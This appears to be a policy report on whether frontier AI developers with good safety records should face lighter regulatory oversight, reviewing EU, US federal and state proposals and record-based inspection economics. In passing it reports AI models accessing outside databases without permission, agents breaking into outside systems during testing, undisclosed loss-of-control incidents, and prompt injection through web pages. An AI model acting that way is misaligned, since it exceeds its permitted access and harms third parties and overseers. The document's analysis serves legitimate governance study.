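# Should AI developers with good safety records earn lighter regulatory oversight?

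## What it would mean for an AI developer to earn lighter oversight

A company earns lighter oversight when a regulator reduces its checks on the company because it has judged the company trustworthy. Regulators of trade, aviation, farming and road haulage have all offered some version of this. A company's trusted status is the formal standing that entitles it to such treatment.

Governments are still writing the rules under which AI developers might earn lighter oversight. The rules concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators usually define these companies by computing power and size. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes covering any company that has started training a model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations and has spent at least $100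 million on training in the past year. Only a handful of companies are that large.

### What there is to lighten

Oversight of a frontier developer usually starts with a safety framework, a published document in which the developer states which dangers it tests its models for, which results would oblige it to act, and what it would then do. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes how California, New York and Illinois have built their laws around frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. An incident report notifies the government that something serious has gone wrong, such as a model getting into an outside database without permission. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that models have already done this.

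Governments can also test models and audit developers themselves, or have someone else do it. Model testing means running a model on tasks to learn whether it can, for example, break into computer systems or help someone build a biological weapon. An audit examines the company. ARI explains that a regulator needs both because tests can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold while its developer did nothing, and an audit can reveal that nobody ran the tests. ARI also notes that an auditor might assess whether the developer follows its own framework or whether the framework is good enough. A company could follow its framework even if that framework is too weak.

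The heaviest check is approval before release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reported that President Trump's June 2026 order invited developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system.

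Much of this oversight is very new, and a regulator who wanted to reward a careful developer today would find few routine inspections to remove. California's law gives the state no systematic way to verify that a developer keeps to its framework, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Older industries typically have a baseline inspection, the minimum set of checks that every company gets however good its record, and trusted companies move towards that minimum. Governments have not yet established such a baseline for frontier AI.

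### The forms it could take

The simplest form of lighter oversight is fewer inspections. Under record-based inspection, the regulator decides how often to inspect a developer based on what earlier inspections or reports found. The regulator could also make approval decisions faster for trusted developers, perhaps in ten days instead of the thirty that others wait.

Delegation means letting a company's own staff or a private body make findings that the regulator would otherwise make. In AI the private body would probably be an independent verification organization (IVO), which a government licenses to assess developers' safety practices. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two of three federal bills before Congress would rely on IVOs, while the third would place government evaluators inside the companies. Delegation is *earned* only if it depends on the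 company's conduct. Under ARI's plan, each area of risk would move from one phase to the next according to the supply of competent IVOs, regardless of a developer's record. Government examiners would do all the work at first. Later, each developer would face a government examiner and an IVO of its own choosing in every area of risk. In the final phase it would face two IVOs, one that it picks and one that the government assigns.

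Under a presumption of compliance, a company that follows a recognized code is taken to meet the law unless shown otherwise. The number of inspections may stay the same, but the burden of proof moves to the regulator. Protection from liability is a borderline case of lighter oversight, because it relaxes what courts do after a harm without changing inspections. *Liability for misuse of models* discusses a version proposed by the policy analyst Dean Ball, in which developers supervised by licensed private bodies would gain a safe harbor from lawsuits. The safe harbor would not cover harm from a loss of control, where an AI system escapes its developer's direction.

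Relaxing the rules for every developer is different from letting some developers earn lighter oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the state's legislature dropped a requirement for full shutdown capability that had been in an earlier, vetoed bill. That change benefited careless developers as much as careful ones.

### Four grounds that people confuse

An insurer setting a driver's premium might consider a past record, such as ten years without a claim; a present assessment of competence, such as a good performance in a driving test that morning; or a promise to follow a code, such as a signed pledge to respect the speed limit. It might also consider small size. A moped rider pays less than a lorry driver because a moped would do less damage, whatever the insurer thinks of the rider.

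Each of these reasons for lighter oversight needs its own kind of evidence. A safety record is informative only if someone looked for problems, and looked about equally hard at every company being compared. An assessment of competence is only as reliable as the examiners, and it becomes outdated when key staff leave or the company changes how it trains models. A promise shows what a company intended when it signed. Someone still has to check whether the company kept it, so a promise alone is a weak reason for lighter oversight.

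A developer that gets lighter oversight because it is small has not earned it. The original FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, set requirements that varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under such tiers, a reckless small company would get lighter oversight than a cautious large one.

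The slogan "trust but verify" adds to the confusion about what it means to earn lighter oversight. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) used it for an approach that draws on the industry's expertise while outsiders verify its safety claims. California then left the design of safety practices to the developers, who hold much of the technical knowledge. This is trust in the industry as a whole, because developers get this latitude without having to earn it and don't get more of it for a better safety record.

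### Trusting a company and trusting a product

US regulators approve drugs one at a time, which works because what a drugmaker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. But a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) draw this contrast in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* and group AI developers with banks. Users keep finding ways around a model's safeguards, and attackers plant instructions in web pages that AI agents read. A developer may also fail to vet an employee who later sabotages its safety systems, or let a foreign government steal an algorithm, and testing a model would catch neither of these failures.

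They conclude that statutes should cover large developers as organizations. This does not imply that any developer deserves fewer checks, since a regulator can supervise a company closely because it has little trust in that company.

A developer's good record is also a poor guide to what its next model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gained its ability largely by reasoning at length before answering, and o1-mini, a far smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A regulator could have known everything about OpenAI's earlier conduct and learned little from it about what those two models could do. A good record is therefore more relevant to how often a regulator should audit a developer's procedures than to whether it should test a new model.

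### The case for lighter oversight

If a regulator can tell careful companies from careless ones, it can spend less time on the careful ones and more on the others. This matters because inspectors are scarce. ARI thinks a government could keep enough expertise to examine frontier developers but probably not enough people to examine every developer in every area of risk. The benefit may be modest in AI because there are few companies to sort; Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier firms in the United States. One could test the argument by checking whether regulators that eased off on trusted companies moved the hours elsewhere and found more problems there, since simply cutting staff would not have improved safety.

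The prospect of lighter checks could also give companies a reason, besides the fear of fines, to spend on safety. The evidence for this is easy to misread, because companies in a trusted-company program may look better because better companies joined, not because the program improved them. A fair test would track the same companies before and after they joined and compare them with similar companies that could not join. Lighter checks would also have to work better than other rewards, such as the tax credits and procurement incentives favored in AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation*, which would leave every check in place.

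The argument for speed is that waiting hurts both the developer and its customers, who get security fixes and defensive tools later. The time saved is simple to measure, but it is harder to find out whether products given a short review needed more recalls or emergency repairs than those given the full one.

Some people also expect more candid reporting, since a company on good terms with its regulator has less to fear from admitting a near miss. But a status that depends on a clean record could easily discourage candor, because every honest report puts that status at risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn of a similar problem with a law that applies only to models with dangerous properties, which would give developers a reason not to look for them. If candor improved, reports of minor incidents would rise after companies gained trusted status, but serious accidents would not. A fall in both would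 be ambiguous, because the companies might have become safer or might just be reporting less.

### The case against

When catastrophes are rare, a clean record is weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless developer runs a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and a careful one 0.1%. After ten years, about 90% of careless developers and 99% of careful ones will have had no catastrophe. A regulator who began with even odds on whether a company was careful should, after ten clean years, raise the chance only to about 52%, even though a careless company is ten times as dangerous. Minor lapses happen more often, so a regulator might use those instead, provided they predict the major ones. Researchers can test whether they do by using accident data from other industries.

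Regulators who check a company less also find fewer of its problems, so trusted companies can look safer than others only because they are checked less. This error is called detection bias. Regulators can't assume that developers will report the problems that inspections miss. ARI (2026) and other groups told the US Senate in September that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Regulators can correct for detection bias by inspecting a random sample of trusted and ordinary companies, equally thoroughly and without warning, and comparing the results.

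Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery. Regulators may depend on a company to explain its own technology, or hope to work there one day, and the pool of AI experts is small. Since finishing their work on the Carnegie report, one of Ziosi's co-authors has joined the California office that receives AI incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves are ordinary and don't reflect badly on the people who make them, but they mean that regulators know the people they oversee.

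Delegating oversight to private auditors adds a risk that they will try to please whoever hires them. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated would let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that auditors would then compete to sell "the least bothersome audits". One could test for this by having two auditors examine the same developer, one chosen by the developer and one by the government, and seeing whose findings are milder. The last phase of ARI's plan would routinely produce that comparison.

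Complacency is a loss of vigilance, in the company or the regulator, after a period without visible failures. It can set in without any change of loyalty if people come to feel that a check that has found nothing for years is a waste of time. If complacency is a real danger, surprise inspections should find more lapses the longer a company has had lighter oversight.

Finally, a track record takes time to build, which gives incumbents an advantage over newcomers. Access to regulators can have a similar effect. In the US, for example, officials completed a review framework on 1 August 2026 and previewed it to selected companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations argued that the secrecy entrenched the biggest labs, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing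 AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished in September. That advantage came from access rather than good conduct, but a status that rewarded long service could favor incumbents in much the same way. Evidence of this would be newcomers gaining trusted status less often than established firms with equally good practices, or waiting a long time for it.

### Where the evidence has to come from

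No regulator has run a program of this kind for frontier developers, so most of the evidence comes from other industries. Customs agencies run trusted-trader programs, in which importers who meet security standards face fewer border inspections. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees make many of the findings needed to approve a new design. In British "earned recognition" schemes, regulators visit or stop a business less often because an approved assurance scheme, or data the business shares, already indicates that it complies.

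Customs, aviation and earned recognition each resemble AI in a different way. Customs officers deal with a few companies that are hiding something among many that are not, and the number of shipments gives auditors plenty of data. Aviation is the closest match, because aircraft makers are few and large, they know far more about their products than the regulator does, and their worst failures are rare and deadly. Earned recognition mostly covers businesses such as farms and lorry fleets, whose failures are common enough to measure but seldom catastrophic. AI developers change their products faster than any of these industries, so a good record stays informative for less time.

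## What AI laws and proposals reward now

AI laws and bills mostly give developers lighter treatment for being small or for promising to follow a code. Some add checks or raise fines after a developer does something wrong, but almost nothing in them removes a check because a developer has behaved well for years.

### Europe rewards a signature

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also manage the large-scale risks those models create. Providers can choose their own way to show that they comply, or they can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025.

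According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the code, which gives them more predictability and less administrative work. Suppose two companies test their models equally well for the ability to help build a biological weapon, but only one has signed the code. The signatory just has to show that it followed the code, while the other company has to convince officials that its own procedure satisfies the EU AI Act, which takes more paperwork and is less certain to succeed.

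This is close to a presumption of compliance, but the Act reserves that presumption for companies that follow official European technical standards. Companies may rely on the code until those standards exist. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when setting a fine.

None of this depends on a company's safety record. Any provider can sign the EU's code of practice by having a senior executive complete a form and email it to the European Commission. A startup can sign on the same terms as Google, and those terms don't improve for companies that keep their commitments year after year. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) names 21 full signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and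 copyright rules.

The promise still has some value because it gives the Commission a fixed text to check a company against, and several years of checks would produce a record. But the Commission only gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026, and a few months of enforcement can't show whether signatories comply better than other companies. Any later comparison will have to allow for a selection effect, because companies that already followed most of the code had the least to lose by signing it.

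### The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by size

The most detailed US federal text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. In June the two had released a much broader discussion draft, which also covered workforce training and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The July bill sets three levels of duties, each adding to the one before.

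| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the Commerce Department; hire an outside auditor every year |
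| Very large frontier | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The annual auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework. The IVO also judges whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

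Representative Scott Franklin, another cosponsor, defended the tiers by saying that regulators should not treat every AI developer alike, Ripon Advance reported. But revenue is an odd measure of danger. A developer must pass both the revenue and spending thresholds to reach a higher tier, so a new lab that had spent $5 billion on AI and earned only $40 million would need neither a safety framework nor an auditor, even if its models were as dangerous as any other developer's. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds over time but not lower them.

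The July text somewhat resembles record-based inspection because problems could bring extra checks, but a good record would never take a developer below these minimums. The IVO would decide how often to report based on how severe the developer's risks are and how they are changing, so it might report on one developer every six months, the minimum frequency, and on another every month. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident or to check whether a developer had made promised corrections.

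The bill could allow lighter treatment in one way. Large developers must send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer proposes and the Under Secretary accepts. The bill sets no criteria for accepting a schedule, so the Under Secretary could use this discretion to reward a good safety record or to favor a developer with good connections.

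### A record test for the verifiers

The bill does judge IVOs by their record. To get a license, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models that the IVO verified turn out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe. The IVO can keep its license if it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make.

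Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, likes this arrangement because it leaves IVOs free to improve their methods while holding them accountable for the results. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, similarly argues that a law with detailed technical standards would fall behind as capabilities and best practices change.

An IVO could do poor work for years without a disaster revealing it. The bill partly addresses this by making inadequate protection a reason to revoke a license, even if no harm has occurred. The Under Secretary could also order a fresh assessment to check an IVO's findings. The bill sets no minimum number of repeat assessments, so whether they would happen often enough to deter careless work depends on the budget and the Under Secretary.

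Developers would choose and pay their own IVOs, which gives an IVO a reason to be lenient. For the annual audit, the bill bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. An auditor could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again next year. Experiments in other industries have tested how much it matters who picks and pays the auditor.

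Trahan has since revised the bill, though Obernolte has not formally signed on. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three main federal bills, with no binding federal safety standards. It would still rely on IVOs and let the government block dangerous models. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered, but the revised one would not override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe nothing in the revision that ties the checks a developer faces to its record.

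### Heavier bills, and the states

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A faster track for trusted developers would help them more here than under any other federal proposal, since every day of waiting for approval delays a product. But Hashim and colleagues report no such track among the bill's main features. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and wrote that the law should require it of every company, so a developer that had volunteered would not get lighter oversight in return.

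The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The published descriptions mention no relief for developers with good safety records. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so developers could not earn such relief soon even if Congress added it.

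State laws also base their requirements on a developer's size. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers. The maximum fine rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, but the law offers no reward for a good record. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Clean audits would not exempt a developer from later ones.

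California's SB 53 has one provision that resembles the European code. State officials may designate a federal standard for incident reporting, and a developer that declares it will follow that standard counts as complying with the state's reporting rules for as long as it follows the standard. This saves the developer from reporting twice, regardless of its safety record.

Legislators may have had good reasons to leave out safety records. Frontier developers have only just begun to file reports under these laws, so a regulator would have little to judge them by. A company's revenue is also easier to check than its carefulness, and harder for the company to dispute in court.

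### What a developer could get in return for private oversight

Legislators often know too little about AI to write good technical rules, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. To address both problems, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the outcomes these regulators must achieve. Competition would give the regulators a reason to find better and cheaper methods, but it could also tempt them to attract companies by being lenient. The government would therefore have to check their results and withdraw licenses from those that failed. A developer could choose its regulator, but a good safety record would not exempt it from oversight.

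Dean Ball's safe harbor plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers developers much more. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer certified by its private overseer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball argues, in part, that courts are a poor place to make AI policy because they rule case by case, after the harm is done. The protection would also give developers a strong reason to accept oversight.

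The developer would earn this protection by passing a current assessment rather than by having a good safety record. That suits a fast-changing industry, because a new certificate can take account of new models. But if the private body set its standards too low, a developer with poor safety practices would be protected from claims by people its customers harmed, and those people would bear the losses from the body's mistake.

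Later proposals have mostly moved away from protecting developers. The July US House of Representatives bill leaves developers exposed to lawsuits and gives immunity to IVOs instead. Someone injured by a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. This might attract more firms into a business where one mistake could otherwise bankrupt them, but it also makes the risk of losing a license nearly their only incentive to be careful.

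In its June 2026 federal blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI doesn't ask for blanket protection either. It argues that liability rules should preserve accountability for severe harms. It would accept annual independent audits and a mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safety measures but couldn't block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that evaluating models well takes expertise from several sources, not a single gatekeeper, and that a new institution should take on duties gradually.

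The deadline would protect developers from delays at an understaffed agency, but it would also allow the release of untested models whenever the agency was overwhelmed, which is most likely when several powerful models arrive at once. OpenAI also proposes that the government define when a new version of a model needs another evaluation. This would lighten checks on products that had changed little, without anyone having to decide whether the company deserved it. That may be a more practical way to reduce oversight than trusted status in an industry that constantly updates its products.

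### A government share that never goes away

ARI's three-phase plan would keep the government more involved than OpenAI's would. No matter how many competent IVOs there were, the government would always decide for itself whether a framework was good enough. In every phase, it would also carry out some of the examinations in each area of risk.

ARI gives practical reasons for this permanent share. Government examiners who stop examining lose touch with the technology and can no longer repeat an IVO's work. Officials can also compare an IVO's findings with those of government examiners. If government examiners found serious problems at four in ten developers, and an IVO found them at one in ten similar developers, officials would have a reason to look harder at that IVO. The plan would therefore give any later scheme of lighter oversight a baseline inspection that officials understand from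 experience, which AI regulation now lacks.

Under ARI's plan, if a developer showed that a stronger safety measure was feasible, the government could require it of all developers in the next cycle. Standards would never fall below the previous level of safety. A careful developer might welcome this because its competitors would have to bear the same costs, but it might also hesitate to demonstrate a measure that could become compulsory. Lighter inspections would give it a reason to demonstrate the measure, but ARI doesn't propose them.

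### Control without published criteria

While Congress debated these plans, the federal government began deciding case by case whether models could be released. The June 2026 executive order had described its review as voluntary, but by autumn, according to ARI, the administration was regularly preventing releases based on "unspecified criteria". Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

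Developers can't usefully earn trust under this arrangement because they don't know what would count. If officials approve one lab's model in five days and hold another's for a month, outsiders can't tell whether the first lab had better safeguards, a weaker model or better contacts. A lab that wants faster treatment may learn more from hiring a former official than from hiring another safety researcher. Officials can argue for discretion because new models can pose dangers that nobody listed in advance, and because publishing exact tests can teach companies to pass them without becoming safer. This justifies keeping some test questions secret, but not hiding what the tests are for or what happens to a developer that fails.

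The July FRONTIER Act proposes a more open emergency power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to describe the risk and state the conditions for lifting it. An initial order could last up to 45 days. A longer order would need a written finding and could last up to 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding, and the developer could challenge the longer order in court. No federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on this ground in any other way.

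Voluntary agreements haven't filled the gap. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September. In the same month, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during testing, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The government had no public rule for how these promises or failures should affect a company's next release.

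The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a more extreme case. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

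This dispute was about military purchasing, so it is only indirect evidence about safety inspections, but it does show that "trustworthy" can mean opposite things to different officials. A safety regulator might well want a developer to be able to change a model after delivery, for example to repair a safeguard that users had learned to bypass. The Pentagon treated that kind of influence as a danger. A law that grants trusted status would have to state what the company is trusted to do, or officials could withdraw the status for reasons unrelated to safety.

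### Anthropic's draft bill

Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and that the company pledged to do so itself. Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, and Shakeel Hashim criticized it as weak. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act from July would require a federal official to approve each evaluator's independence and methods.

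The bills that followed show little sign that legislators gave Anthropic's drafting suggestions more weight because of its reputation for safety. By early December Congress had two new proposals that Hashim and colleagues call the strongest and most comprehensive so far, and one of them would put government evaluators inside Anthropic's offices. The leak may have limited any influence the company had, so one episode can't show how much a good reputation helps in private. But the episode is a reason not to give trusted developers more say in rulemaking. A developer can be careful with its models and still prefer lenient rules, and a regulator who trusts its engineers could easily start to trust its lobbyists too.

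### Would trusted status shut out newcomers?

Current rules place fairly light burdens on new companies. Size thresholds exempt them from the heavier duties, and the European code is open to them from their first day. Trusted status that depended on a long record would instead put them at a disadvantage. Suppose trusted developers got a decision on each new model in ten days and everyone else waited thirty. A newcomer with equally safe models would lose twenty days of sales on every release, or eighty days a year if it had four releases.

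How much this matters depends on what else keeps newcomers out. A company that had spent $10 billion on AI in three years, as the FRONTIER Act's top level requires, could afford an auditor, so audit fees would probably deter few serious competitors at the frontier. Delay is harder to offset with money, because the newcomer's customers may sign contracts with an older company while they wait, and the model may no longer be the best available when it comes out.

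Under OpenAI's blueprint, a newcomer could lose out even without a formal trusted status. OpenAI argues that safety rules should not lock today's industry structure into law, but it would bar federal agencies from using frontier AI systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. If CAISI had a backlog and tested the biggest companies first, a newcomer could release its model to the public once the deadline passed but couldn't sell it to federal agencies. A shortage of IVOs could have a similar effect. The July FRONTIER Act at least calls for an annual report to Congress on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps new ones from entering the market.

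A regulator can fairly check a newcomer more closely because it knows less about it, but this becomes unfair if the newcomer can do nothing except wait for the checks to ease. A regulator could avoid this by counting examinations passed instead of years in business, and by letting a new developer volunteer for several thorough examinations early on. It could also assess the company's staff and procedures directly, as the US Food and Drug Administration tried in a pilot with medical software developers. Either option would cost the regulator more at the start, and it would have to examine new companies promptly so that waiting for an examiner didn't become a new barrier.

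## Theory of inspection based on past records

Since the 1980s, economists have built models of record-based inspection, mostly for polluters and taxpayers. In these models, a regulator can get more compliance from a limited number of inspections by being more lenient with companies that passed their last one. The models also predict that many of these companies will break the rules.

### Why a company would comply at all

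In the simplest model, a company looks only one period ahead. It complies if the chance of inspection, p, times the fine, F, is at least as large as the cost of complying, c:

p × F ≥ c

Suppose complying costs a company $1 million and the fine for violating is $1.5 million. The company complies only if its chance of inspection is at least two in three. If the chance is one in two, it expects to pay $750,000 in fines, so violating is cheaper.

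A regulator that could impose larger fines could inspect less often, but fines have limits. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) explains that statutes often cap them, the public may find a severe but rarely used penalty unfair, and no company can pay more than it owns. Some large companies have moved their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets.

When fines are low and inspections rare, the one-period rule predicts widespread violation. Yet US companies appeared to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though penalties could be light. Connecticut officials, for example, recorded about 800 violations in an average year and fined only 21 of them, for an average of $221. In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington suggested that companies comply because they also care about how the regulator will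 treat them later.

### Harrington's two groups

In Harrington's model, the regulator inspects a trusted group of companies rarely and a watched group often. Every inspection reveals for certain whether the company is complying. A trusted company that fails an inspection moves to the watched group. A watched company that passes one returns to the trusted group with a probability that the regulator sets. Uninspected companies stay in their current group.

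The company in the earlier example has a compliance cost of 1 and faces a fine of 1.5. Its chance of inspection is 0.1 in the trusted group and 0.5 in the watched group, and one clean inspection restores trust. Its discount factor is 0.9, so it treats a cost of 1 next period like a cost of 0.9 today. Under the one-period rule it would violate in both groups, because its expected fines of 0.15 and 0.75 are less than the cost of complying.

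Now suppose it violates while trusted and complies while watched. Let T and W be its expected lifetime costs, in today's money, when it starts in the trusted and watched groups:

T = 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × T + 0.1 × W)

W = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × T + 0.5 × W)

Each equation adds this period's cost to the discounted cost of the future. A trusted violator expects a fine of 0.15 now, then has a 90% chance of staying trusted and a 10% chance of moving to the watched group. A watched company pays 1 to comply and has an even chance of regaining trust. Solving the two equations gives T ≈ 2.70 and W ≈ 4.02. No other policy is as cheap:

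| Policy | Lifetime cost if it starts trusted | Lifetime cost if it starts watched |
|---|---|---|
| Violate while trusted, comply while watched | 2.70 | 4.02 |
| Always violate | 4.34 | 7.50 |
| Always comply | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Comply while trusted, violate while watched | 10.00 | 7.50 |

A watched company could save 0.25 this period by violating, since it would pay an expected 0.75 in fines instead of 1 to comply. But it would give up an even chance of regaining trust, which is worth 4.02 − 2.70, or about 1.33. Half of that, discounted by 0.9, is about 0.60, which is more than the 0.25 saved, so the company does better by complying. Economists call this extra incentive leverage. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the model on students in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* and point out the irony that the "good guys" cheat while the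 "bad guys" comply.

In the long run, as many companies enter the watched group as leave it. Each period, one in ten trusted companies becomes watched and one in two watched companies becomes trusted, so the trusted group must be five times as large. Each company spends five sixths of its time trusted and violating, and one sixth watched and complying, so overall compliance is about 17%.

### What the regulator saves

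Under this scheme, the regulator inspects the average company in one period out of six. If it spread the same inspections evenly, a violator's expected fine would be only 0.25, and nobody would comply. Basing inspections on past records therefore raises compliance from zero to 17% with the same number of inspections.

Uniform inspection is a weak baseline, though. Without looking at anyone's record, the regulator could pick a quarter of the companies at random, inspect each of them in two periods out of three forever, and never inspect the rest. This would take the same number of inspections and produce 25% compliance.

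Harrington's scheme does better when the regulator chooses its numbers well. Moffett, Bohara and Gawande (2004) explain in *Governance and Performance* that the best version charges trusted violators no fine and watched violators the maximum, which makes trust as valuable as possible. If the regulator does this, inspects trusted companies 2.5% of the time and watched ones 35%, and restores trust after 36% of clean inspections, it still gets 17% compliance. But it now inspects the average company in only 8% of periods, compared with the 11% it would need if it watched a fixed group.

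Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found a scheme that needs even fewer inspections. The regulator never inspects trusted companies, but moves some of them at random into a watched group, which they leave once they pass an inspection. With the example's costs and fines, this scheme would need inspections in just over 4% of periods to achieve 17% compliance. A company's record affects when it leaves the watched group, but not whether it enters. Most of the reduction in inspections therefore comes from the prospect of escaping scrutiny, rather than from skill at identifying bad companies. However, Friesen's scheme can't reach high compliance targets, while Harrington's sometimes can.

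### Where the violations go

In the example, only trusted companies commit violations, and the regulator takes ten periods on average to catch a given one. Each period it catches about 8% of all companies, so if it assumes the rest comply, it will report 92% compliance when the true figure is 17%.

Heyes notes that regulators' published statistics usually count a firm as compliant if nobody has shown a violation. In 1979 the US General Accounting Office estimated that only 3% of the pollution sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Heyes adds that cutting inspections can make published compliance rise. This severe detection bias would make a program of lighter oversight look successful as soon as it started.

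Compliance costs vary among real companies, so a real trusted group would be more mixed. Friesen derives two cost thresholds. With the example's fines and inspection chances, a company whose compliance costs are below 0.15 always complies, one between 0.15 and about 2.17 complies only while watched, and one above 2.17 never complies. The first kind would stay trusted forever and deserve it, but a regulator that saw only a few clean years could not easily tell such a company from a violator that had escaped inspection.

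Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's results may not hold when companies differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs. Moffett and colleagues explain that if many companies can comply cheaply, letting trusted violators off without a fine tempts even these companies to violate, although the same leniency can work on reluctant companies.

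### Changing the numbers

The results are sensitive to the regulator's choices:

| Change to the original example | Compliance | Periods with an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 17% | 17% |
| Trusted companies face a 0.2 chance of inspection | 29% | 29% |
| Trusted companies face a 0.4 chance of inspection | 0% | 50% |
| The fine is 3 | 17% | 17% |
| The fine is 10 | 100% | 10% |
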